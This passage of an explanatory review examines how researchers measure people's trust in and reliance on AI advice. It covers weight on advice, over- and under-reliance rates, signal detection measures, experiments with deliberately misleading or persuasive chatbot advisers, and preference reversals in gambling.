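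The shortfall also reduces accuracy. Under the same assumptions, someone who gave the algorithm's advice a weight of exactly 0.34 would reduce their typical error by 34%, while someone who gave the stranger's advice a weight of exactly 0.24 would reduce it by 20%. The ideal weights would have reduced it by 94% and 29%, respectively. People who received the algorithm's advice therefore gained more accuracy than those who received the stranger's, but they also fell further short of the gain they could have had. Real crowds share some of their errors, so 94% is an upper limit.

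A participant who is better than average at the task should give a stranger's guess a weight below 0.5. If their typical error is half the stranger's, the ideal weight is 0.2. But not everyone can be better than average, so this cannot explain the shortfall for the whole group.

Researchers can rarely work out an ideal weight so easily. Logg and colleagues note that nobody has a clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. A study that compares an algorithm with a doctor can therefore show which one people prefer, but researchers must also know how accurate each one is to conclude that people use the algorithm too little.

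### Two verdicts on used-car prices

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually judge reliance against the correct answers. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Reliance is appropriate when people do neither. A single figure cannot separate the two errors, so researchers need separate rates for right and wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to each kind of advice separately, in addition to overall accuracy and people's opinions.

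Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and the verdict of an AI system, GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. The researchers selected the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. The table shows what participants did, as a share of all 3,840 decisions.

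| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Overrode the AI | 20.8% | 9.7% |
| Total | 75% | 25% |

Participants rejected 28% of the right advice (20.8 / 75) and followed 61% of the wrong advice (15.3 / 25). These rates suggest over-trust, because they accepted most of the AI's mistakes. But participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and followed wrong advice in only 15.3%. Most of their errors therefore came from rejecting the AI, which suggests under-trust.

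Both calculations are correct. The AI gave right advice three times as often as wrong advice, so even a fairly low rate of rejecting right advice produced more errors than a high rate of following wrong advice.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains why following an AI about as often as it is right doesn't show that people trust it appropriately. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, all their decisions could be right if they override only its mistakes, or just a third could be right if they override only correct advice. The people judging car prices followed the AI in 69.5% of decisions and it was right in 75%, so a researcher could conclude that their trust was about right. But with those same rates, they could have been right anywhere from 44.5% to 94.5% of the time. They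 were actually right 63.9% of the time, and overriding the same number of verdicts at random would have given about 60%, so their judgment about when to override added only about 4 percentage points.

Whether over-trust or under-trust is the more useful verdict depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If both kinds are equally harmful, participants relied on the AI too little, because they would have been right more often (75% of the time) by always following it. The AI was right in 68% of the cases where they overrode it, but their overrides also caught some of its mistakes. If missing one of those mistakes is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as a needless override (20.8 / 9.7), participants did better than they would have by always following the AI.

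### Decisions where the person and the AI disagree

Mishra and colleagues showed the AI's verdict together with the listing, so they did not know what participants would have answered on their own. Some of the people who followed wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers who record a first answer can leave these cases out. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed for this purpose:

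- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the AI is right and the person's first answer is wrong.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the AI is wrong and the person's first answer is right.

A person who always resolved disagreements with the AI correctly would have a rate of 1 on both measures. Neither rate counts cases where the person's first answer already matches the AI's.

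Researchers use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both rates only where the person and the AI initially disagree. Raees and Papangelis found three competing schemes in their review. If a person and an AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, one scheme counts this as over-reliance and another does not count it at all. If a person abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one, two of the schemes count this as successful reliance, while the third labels it "beneficial over-reliance".

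Including or excluding initial agreement can make a large difference. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people in Japan to make 50 yes-or-no predictions with advice from AI models that were right 70% of the time. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice. These are the averages for people who had a single AI adviser:

| Prediction task | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
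|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Whether someone wants a second date | 0.82 | 0.43 |

In the reoffending task, people's final answers matched the AI's 80% of the time, although the AI was right only 70% of the time. This could look like over-trust. But when people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only a third of the time, which could look like under-trust. The first figure is higher because people agreed with the AI in roughly 70% of cases before seeing its advice.

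The cases where participants initially disagreed with the AI give a better idea of how well they used its advice. Participants in this task gave the right final answer in 49% of these cases. The reported averages imply that the AI was right in about 60–65% of them, so participants would have done better by switching to its answer every time. Tsuchiya and Baba also found that agreement was higher with a panel of five AIs than with one (0.85 against 0.80), but the increase in switching was not statistically significant, so they did not interpret the higher agreement as greater reliance.

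A larger analysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), shows how the choice of cases can reverse the conclusion about whether people trust AI too much or too little. It combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases. It disagreed with people's own judgment and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People adopted the AI's advice in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong.

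Suppose 1,000 cases match these averages exactly, and people never abandon an answer that the AI shares. They reject correct advice in 139 cases and switch to wrong advice in 26. In another 100 cases, they and the AI make the same mistake from the start.

| Cases counted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 139 of 770 (18%) | 126 of 230 (55%) |
| Initial disagreements only | 139 of 210 (66%) | 26 of 130 (20%) |

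Across all cases, people seem to accept the AI's mistakes much more readily than they reject its right answers. When they disagree with the AI, they seem to stick to their own answers. The second row is better evidence of how advice changes people's minds, because the 100 shared mistakes would have happened without any advice. The first row is more useful for measuring how many of the AI's mistakes people accept, whatever the reason.

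### Two ways of computing acceptance

Even the share of advice that people accept when they disagree depends on how researchers calculate it. In six of the ten datasets, the same people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could count how often each person switched. In the other four, some people answered without the AI and others answered with it. The researchers estimated acceptance in these datasets by comparing the two groups on each case:

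acceptance = (share disagreeing without advice − share disagreeing with advice) / share disagreeing without advice

For example, if 40% of people disagree with the AI's answer before seeing it and 30% disagree after, the estimated acceptance is the 10-point drop divided by 40, or 25%. But this calculation captures only the net change. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 initially disagree and 14 of them switch to the AI's answer, while 4 of the other 60 switch away from it. The number who disagree still falls from 40 to 30, but counting the switches to the AI's answer directly gives an acceptance of 14 / 40, or 35%, for the same behaviour.

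The formula for comparing groups is also undefined when everyone without advice already agrees with the AI. Berger and colleagues set acceptance to zero in these cases, as if people had rejected the advice. This probably lowers the estimate more for right advice than for wrong advice, since people and AI are likely to agree on easy cases. But the researchers also set negative values to zero, which can raise the average. The 34% figure mixes both methods, so it is less precise than it looks.

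### Willingness to follow and ability to tell

People may follow more correct advice because they have become better at recognising it or because they follow more advice, whether correct or not. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Turning up a smoke alarm's sensitivity makes it catch more fires, but also makes it go off more often for burnt toast. Only a better sensor would catch more fires without more false alarms.

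Berger and colleagues apply this idea to AI advice. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that people follow when they initially disagree, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the same share for wrong advice. From these they calculate two numbers:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′, measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong and is zero for someone who follows both equally often. The second, c, is positive for people who generally tend to reject advice and negative for people who generally tend to accept it.

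The average rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people could only slightly tell right advice from wrong and were reluctant to follow either.

Berger and colleagues also tested an alternative in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −0.3. The second person separated right from wrong AI judgments only slightly better, but agreed with the AI far more often. Because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the first person, this method was more accurate overall by about 4.5 percentage points.

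The experiment on car prices also shows why the two abilities need separate measures. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each. The fuller display raised the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it also lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. Applying the same formulas to all decisions, c moves from about −0.3 to −0.6, while d′ rises only from 0.3 to 0.4. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people simply agreed with the AI more often and did not become better at spotting its errors. (These values of c are not comparable with those of Berger and colleagues, because they include people who would have agreed with the AI anyway.)

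Final accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Mishra and colleagues use final accuracy as their main measure of appropriate reliance, so by that measure reliance improved. A researcher who looked only at responses to wrong advice would report that over-reliance got worse.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. For example, a person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to rely on it too little. Yet most of that person's errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance.

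Their own definition compares how often people choose the AI's answer in disagreements with how often an ideal decision-maker would with the same information. It does not require people to know in hindsight when the AI was wrong. If the AI is more likely to be right in every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker follows it every time, including when it turns out to be wrong. Under the usual definition, this ideal decision-maker would have an over-reliance rate of 100%.

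Guo and colleagues then divide the loss in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admissions test with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, which supported the original suspicion of over-reliance. But this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases, so a warning to trust it less would have helped little.

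The rate of over-reliance can also be a poor guide to how much harm it does. In a computer simulation, *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found the highest rate when a poor AI helped with hard tasks (0.280, against 0.119 for a good AI). But regret, a measure of the harm from errors, was much higher with the good AI (0.441 against 0.167). The simulated users of the poor AI lost less because they would have done badly on their own too. The result shows that the two measures can diverge, but not how often this happens among real people.

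### When the AI's accuracy changes

A finding of over-trust or under-trust applies to an AI with a particular accuracy. If the AI improves or gets worse, the finding can become wrong even if people behave as before. The next table, which gives errors as shares of all decisions, shows what would happen if the AI's accuracy changed while people kept rejecting 28% of right advice and following 61% of wrong advice, as in the experiment on car prices.

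| AI's accuracy | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.9% | 30.6% | 55.5% |
| 60% | 16.6% | 24.5% | 58.9% |
| 75% | 20.8% | 15.3% | 63.9% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 6.1% | 68.9% |

When the AI's accuracy is below about 69%, most of people's errors come from following wrong advice. Above that level, most come from rejecting right advice. With the least accurate AI in the table, people are right more often than the AI, so their overrides do more good than harm. With the most accurate AI, their accuracy is 21 percentage points lower than the AI's. The same habits would therefore look like over-trust in an early version of the system and under-trust in a later, more accurate one.

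A conclusion about design can also stop holding when the AI's accuracy changes. The fuller display of the AI's verdicts on car prices improved people's accuracy because the AI was usually right. With an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the same effect on people's behaviour would make their decisions worse.

The ideal weight to give an AI's numerical advice depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose someone gives an AI's estimates a weight of 0.5, which is ideal if they and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If an update halves the AI's typical error, the ideal weight rises to 0.8, and a person who keeps using 0.5 relies on the AI too little. If the AI's typical error doubles instead, perhaps because the cases are unfamiliar, the ideal weight falls to 0.2, and a person who keeps using 0.5 relies on it too much.

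According to Berger and colleagues, people do best with no general tendency to accept or reject advice when they and the AI are about equally accurate, and with a tendency to accept it when the AI is more accurate. In their data on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so people would have gained from simply accepting more advice. When people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their willingness to follow the AI's advice was already close to neutral, and they would have gained more from better recognising its mistakes.

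Another of the ten datasets tested how people used ChatGPT 3.5 to judge whether news headlines were true. ChatGPT judged only 52% of the headlines correctly, counting "unsure" as wrong. A finding that people followed it too readily would be a poor guide to how they should treat a much more accurate successor.

An AI's overall accuracy can also hide how its accuracy varies between kinds of cases. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using one AI trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced training made it harder for people to rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Someone might trust such a system too much when it diagnoses dengue and too little when it diagnoses a cold, and an average over all patients could hide both.

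As an AI improves, people may follow it more often, which would reduce under-reliance, but they may also become worse at recognising the mistakes it still makes. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as AI becomes more capable, because its wrong answers become more convincing. A better AI could therefore deserve more reliance overall while its users catch a smaller share of its errors.

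People's skills can change too. Berger and colleagues warn that relying on AI advice may erode them. If that happens, people who once corrected the AI's mistakes by overriding it could start to introduce new ones, even if the AI stays the same.

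## AI assistants: stated trust and reliance in conversation

In most of the studies so far, the AI's advice was a number or a verdict, sometimes with a short explanation. Assistants such as ChatGPT answer in paragraphs, and people can question the answers or object to them. Conversation could make people's trust ratings match their behaviour more closely, because they can test what an assistant knows before acting on its advice. But it could also weaken the match if fluent arguments sway people who don't trust the assistant.

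### Measuring reliance without a number

Researchers can calculate the weight on advice only when the advice is a number. Someone who asks an assistant whether a headache needs a doctor may get a list of warning signs and a suggestion to wait two days. To measure reliance on advice like this, researchers have the assistant argue for one side and ask the person the same question before and after the conversation.

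Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with two possible answers. They recorded the switch fraction, under another name, and how far people's confidence moved. They scored confidence in the assistant's answer as positive and confidence in the other answer as negative, then halved the change in score so that it runs from −100 to 100. For example, someone who is 20% confident in answer A and becomes 70% confident in B after the assistant argues for B moves from −20 to 70, a shift of 45 points. Someone who instead goes from 90% to 10% confident in A shifts by 40 points but does not count as having switched.

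People who are unsure may also change their answer just because someone asks them again. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c) / 2, where c is the person's initial confidence as a fraction. This gives 40% for someone who is 20% confident and zero for someone who is certain. The formula is an assumption about how people guess, since no group answered twice without advice.

Another problem is that advice can change during a conversation. In 4% of conversations, the AI abandoned the answer it was assigned to defend. Among people who had disagreed with the AI, only 8% adopted the assigned answer when the AI abandoned it, compared with 71% when the AI kept defending it. A participant who persuades the assistant to abandon a wrong answer therefore counts as having rejected its advice, even though the two agree by the end.

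### An assistant that is always wrong

In each of the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants answered 30 questions on science, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

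In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant argued only for correct answers, an unhelpful one only for wrong answers, and a mixed one for two of each. The assistant agreed with the participant's answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, which tested reliance, it always disagreed. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the assistant in a real situation and how often it had been wrong.

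The first experiment had 123 students and the second had 128. Only those in the first learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Feedback | Assistant's record | Switched to its answer | Would follow it | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Helpful | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Yes | Mixed | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Unhelpful | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| No | Helpful | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
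| No | Mixed | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| No | Unhelpful | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

When participants received feedback, their ratings and behaviour changed in the same direction. Without feedback, they were as likely to switch after four wrong answers as after four right ones. They still noticed that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often, and they were slightly more willing to follow it in a real situation, though that difference could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that where the two kinds of measure gave different results, people's judgments were generally more sensitive to the assistant's quality than their behaviour was.

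The unhelpful assistant in the first experiment seems to show the sharpest conflict between stated trust and reliance, since participants rated it 2.5 out of 7 but 61% followed it. This is partly because they knew little about the fifth question. Their average confidence in their own answers to these questions was 21%, and people with almost no idea may take advice from a source they distrust. But ignorance can't fully justify switching. When a question has only two answers and an adviser is always wrong, the other answer must be correct, so participants who took the assistant's record seriously should have kept their own answer. They also rated the assistant after learning the answer to the fifth question, so they had more feedback then than when they decided whether to follow it.

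Participants rated the assistant only once, so only their behaviour can show how fast they adjusted. In the first experiment, among participants who disagreed with the unhelpful assistant, the share who switched to its answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. It then rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because participants were much less sure of their own answer to that question. An experiment that ended after four conversations would have found much less reliance on the same assistant. In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

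The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Each student's last conversation was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% of those who talked to the helpful assistant switched to its wrong answer, compared with 21% of those who talked to the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer. Hints changed 17% of answers overall and conversations changed 42%, so the arguments themselves had a large effect.

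Students without feedback rated the unhelpful assistant as less persuasive than the helpful one, even though it had persuaded at least as many people in the last conversation. These results may be consistent, because the rating covered all five conversations, not just the last. Among students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, it persuaded 81% when arguing for a correct answer and 48% when arguing for a wrong one. The ratings may therefore have been a fair summary of the whole session.

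In the fourth experiment, participants recruited online all received feedback, and all five questions came from the same pool. In the first conversation, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. In the last, the figure was 90% for an AI that had always been right and 55% for one that had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. However, an exploratory comparison that accounted for how often the advice was true found an increase from 74% to 90%, so a good record may also increase trust.

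The experiments did not pay participants for accuracy, and real assistants are rarely instructed to mislead people on every question. Participants had trouble recognising that the unhelpful assistant had been. In the first experiment, they rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7 and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. A low trust rating therefore may not show whether people doubt an assistant's knowledge or its honesty.

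### The text and its label

The comparison with human advisers in the fourth experiment gave consistent results. In the first conversation, 50% of participants who disagreed with a human adviser switched, compared with 83% of those who disagreed with the AI. Participants also said they would be more likely to follow the AI in a real situation (5.4, against 4.3 for human advisers with a perfect record).

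Unlike the comparison by Logg and colleagues, which put two labels on the same advice, this one used different advice with no labels. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and the human advisers often knew little about the subject. Most people who talked to the AI recognised it as one, but 53% of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. This belief made no detectable difference to whether they switched. The AI's advantage may therefore have come from what it wrote rather than from people's attitudes towards AI.

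Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the source of a text and its label independently, though they used fixed passages instead of conversations. They asked 142 people to read answers to health questions, such as what to do for burns. Some participants read answers by health professionals and others answers by GPT-4. Each participant saw half of the answers labelled as coming from human professionals and half as coming from AI, regardless of the actual source. The trust score is the average of 13 ratings, each from 1 to 5.

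| Who wrote the answer | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Trust ratings depended on both the true source and the label, but more on the label. On average, the human label raised trust by 0.22 points, while GPT-4's authorship raised it by 0.08. Researchers would therefore report that people trust AI less if they compared only the labels, but slightly more if they compared only the texts. With honest labels, the professionals' text received higher ratings than GPT-4's (4.01 against 3.87), because the AI label lowered trust by more than GPT-4's authorship raised it.

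Trust may explain only part of that advantage. The 13 ratings include whether the information has a clear structure and is easy to understand, and some participants praised AI for its simpler language. The researchers had also checked GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and excluded harmful or irrelevant ones.

Sun and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would act on the information. In a second study, they recorded 40 people's eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature, and used these to predict whether a person's trust rating was high or low. The predictions were right 73% of the time. Researchers could use this method to estimate trust without asking about it, but the study predicted only ratings, so it adds no evidence about reliance.

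### Warmth, personalisation and two kinds of trust

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured ratings and decisions in the same conversations. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether an imaginary city should approve a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Experts recommended the budget, but it would leave less money for other public services. Participants made a first decision, rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, and then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. They then decided again and updated their confidence ratings.

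The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but its style varied. A warm version greeted participants, praised their questions and added emojis. A personalised version explained the arguments through analogies with the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants rated the warm versions as warmer and the personalised ones as better adapted to their background.

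After the second decision, participants rated two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Emotional trust meant feeling secure, comfortable and content in relying on the assistant. The researchers call the other kind competent trust, but its three statements are about whether the assistant is honest, has integrity and gives unbiased information, which is closer to honesty than to ability.

| Assistant | Emotional trust | Competent trust | Fall in confidence in experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
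|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4.60 | 5.09 | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Personalised only | 4.44 | 4.80 | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm only | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm and personalised | 4.47 | 4.79 | 8.2 points | 56% |

Neither warmth nor personalisation reliably changed either kind of trust or detectably changed decisions. In every version, 38–44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. The figures in the last column of the table are higher because they exclude people who had rejected the budget from the start.

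Confidence in the experts depended on the assistant's style. Each feature alone made the assistant less persuasive by this measure, but the version with both did about as well as the version with neither. Decisions showed no evidence that style matters, so a study that recorded only one of these measures would reach a conclusion that depended on which one it chose.

The assistant's influence also looks larger when measured by changed decisions than by stated confidence. Average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60 out of 100, but 57% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds. A small loss of confidence can reverse a close decision, and someone who respects the experts may still prefer to spend the money on other services.

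The 57% may overstate reliance on the assistant, because no group reconsidered the budget without talking to it. Reconsidering alone probably does not explain most of the switches, since only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget moved the other way. But Yazan and colleagues counted a rejection as following the assistant's advice, even though the assistant argued that the budget was too high and encouraged participants to re-evaluate it, and never recommended rejecting it. When advice is open-ended text, researchers have to decide what counts as following it.

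Competent trust was the only kind that predicted reliance. Participants who rated it higher were more likely to reject the budget after the conversation (β = 0.209, p = 0.040), even after controlling for their first decision. The relationship is modest. One more point on the seven-point scale corresponds to an estimated rise in the chance of rejecting the budget from 57% to about 64%. The coefficient for emotional trust was also positive (β = 0.114) but not statistically significant. The two ratings are closely correlated and the researchers did not test the difference between their coefficients, so this is weak evidence that emotional trust matters less. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, so some may have judged the assistant honest because they had just sided with it.

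Higher competent trust predicted a larger loss of confidence in the experts, while higher emotional trust predicted a smaller loss, by nearly the same amount. A study that combined the two into a single trust score could have found no relationship. However, opposite effects can be unstable when the ratings are so closely correlated, so this result needs repeating.

People who reported knowing more about AI, including terms such as "token" and "hallucination", gave lower ratings of competent trust but were more likely to follow the assistant. People who used chatbots more often gave higher ratings of both kinds of trust but were not detectably more likely to follow it. Researchers who asked only about trust might conclude that knowledge of AI makes people more cautious, even though the people who reported more knowledge in this experiment relied on the assistant more.

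### Convenience as a reason to use AI

Participants in these experiments made decisions with an assistant already open. Outside the laboratory, people first decide whether to ask an AI at all, and their reasons may have little to do with trust.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60–75 minutes each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electronics, sometimes with the labels swapped, and talked about where they turn for help. They considered teaching staff more trustworthy than AI because of the staff's experience and knowledge of the subject. They expected AI to invent facts, reason superficially and make mistakes in mathematics, but said they turned to it more than to teaching staff.

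One reason was that AI was always available. A student who called it "terrible at math" said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another was that students worried about seeming incompetent or bothering staff if they asked a teacher. With AI, one said, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me."

Someone can sensibly prefer the source they trust less. Suppose a student thinks a teaching assistant would be right 95% of the time and an AI 80%, and values a correct answer at 10 points. Waiting and embarrassment take away 3 points if the student asks the teaching assistant and none if they ask the AI. The expected benefit is 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 points from the teaching assistant and 8 from the AI. If a warning lowered the student's estimate of the AI's accuracy to 70%, they would trust it less, but it would still be the better choice, at 7 points. Making it less embarrassing to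 ask the teaching assistant could change the student's choice without changing their trust in either source.

In laboratory studies, participants can usually get advice from either an AI or a person with a click, so both take the same effort to ask. Outside the laboratory, a student who needs help at 2 a.m. can ask an AI or wait until morning for a teacher. Frequent use of AI therefore doesn't show that someone would prefer it to a person who was equally easy to ask.

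Eight students from one field cannot show how common this pattern is, and computer science students may be unusually comfortable with AI. Pal and colleagues also relied on what the students said about their habits and did not observe how often the students asked an AI or a teacher. They conclude from the interviews that trust and reliance may operate independently. The students' accounts show that people have reasons other than trust for using AI, but trust could still have some influence.

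The students' accounts also combine using an AI with relying on it. Someone who asks an AI for an explanation and then checks it against a textbook has used the AI but may not have relied on its answer. They may check because they have little trust in the AI. To separate use from reliance, researchers would have to record both how often students ask an AI and how often they accept its answers unchecked. A trust rating might predict unchecked acceptance even if it does not predict how often students ask.

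## Why the methods disagree

Ratings, choices and advice-taking tasks differ in the circumstances in which people respond, as well as in what people are asked. For example, in choice tasks people usually bet on a forecaster before seeing the forecasts that count, while in advice-taking tasks they see the advice before deciding how far to follow it. The table sorts the main cases by these circumstances and counts every algorithm or statistical model as an AI. It leaves out studies with no human alternative, such as the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, because those studies measure how much people use an AI but not whether they favour it over a person.

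| Case | Human alternative | Saw the advice first | Saw errors | Pay at stake | Evaluation | Partial use | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 3b, bet | Oneself | No | No | Yes | Joint | No | Neither |
| Same study, bet | Oneself | No | Yes | Yes | Joint | No | Human |
| Same study, rating | Oneself | No | Yes | No | Joint | – | AI |
| Logg and colleagues, Experiment 3, bet | Oneself | No | No | Yes | Joint | No | AI |
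| Same experiment, bet | Another person | No | No | Yes | Joint | No | AI |
| Experiment 2, choice of adviser | Another person | No | No | Not directly | Joint | Yes | AI |
| Experiment 1A, advice taking | Other people | Yes | No | Yes | Separate | Yes | AI |
| Leffrang and colleagues, advice taking | Expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate | Yes | AI |
| Castelo and colleagues, rating | Expert | No | No | No | Separate | – | Human in 20 of 26 tasks |
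| Schaap and colleagues, £1 investment | Expert | No | No | Yes | Joint | In some versions | Neither |
| Antoniou, verdicts on answers | Economists | Yes | No | Yes | Separate | Case by case | Neither |

### Which differences researchers have tested

The two bets in Study 3b differed only in whether people had seen errors, and Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random. Seeing the errors therefore lowered the share choosing the model from 54% to 42%. The two bets in Experiment 3 differed only in the human alternative, and people were again assigned at random, so the change of alternative caused the gap between 66% and 88%. Experiments also support the role of partial use. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can "(even slightly) modify them".

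The evidence on payment is weaker. Study 2 in the 2015 paper varied how strict the payment rule was, but everyone could earn money, so it did not compare paid with unpaid participants. Schaap and colleagues compared an imagined investment with a real one, but in two separate samples, so differences between the samples could also have affected the result. The pooled analysis by Li and colleagues found a correlation between payment and acceptance of AI, which does not show that payment affected acceptance.

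The difference between joint and separate evaluation has been only partly tested. In Experiment 2, Logg and colleagues randomly assigned people either to receive advice from one adviser or to choose between two, but the people who chose also answered a different kind of question. None of the studies in the table varied whether people saw the advice before committing themselves.

Most studies being compared differ in several aspects of their method at once. After seeing errors, people in the 2015 study favoured the human, while people in the flood experiment by Leffrang and colleagues favoured the algorithm. The two studies differ in the task, the human alternative, the timing of the advice, the type of evaluation and whether people could use the advice in part. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

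Some of the columns are also hard to separate from the measure. Logg and colleagues had to drop weight of advice (WOA) in Experiment 3 because it cannot measure how people weigh advice from themselves. Similarly, an advice-taking task has to show participants the advice. The effect attributed to the measure is therefore partly due to the circumstances that come with it.

The column on errors also oversimplifies, because people who see the same record may notice different things. In two survey experiments on forecasting, Kotzian and colleagues gave participants human and algorithmic information at the same time and found very limited algorithm aversion. Of the mechanisms they compared, selective attention mattered most. Participants were more likely to notice better performance by a human than by an algorithm.

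### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Psychologists knew that preferences can depend on the method of asking long before they studied AI advice. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

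The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, participants saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

The 173 students in the first experiment chose the safer bet about half the time, but they put a higher price on the riskier bet 88% of the time. After choosing the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher in 83% of cases. They did the reverse, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, in only 6% of cases.

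That experiment involved no real money. In another, 14 students received careful individual instruction and played the bets for real on a roulette wheel. The two rates were 56% and 11%, so real stakes did not remove the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

One explanation is that people process the same information differently when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, usually by too little, which inflates the price of a bet with a large prize. When choosing, they have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

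In an advice-taking task, participants also answer with a number, and they already have a starting point in their own first estimate. If they adjust too little from it, they should underweight advice from every source. Because the label on the advice is not a number, it should influence the final estimate less than it would influence a choice between advisers. The theory does not predict which adviser people will favour.

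Both predictions fit the forecasting studies fairly well. In Himmelstein and Budescu's work, participants had clear preferences between sources but did not detectably follow them when revising their forecasts. In the reanalysis with Himmelstein's two-stage model, the label did not affect how far people moved when they compromised. Logg and colleagues' experiments show that a label can still shift the average WOA, so its influence is weaker but not absent.

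### When the most important attribute counts for more

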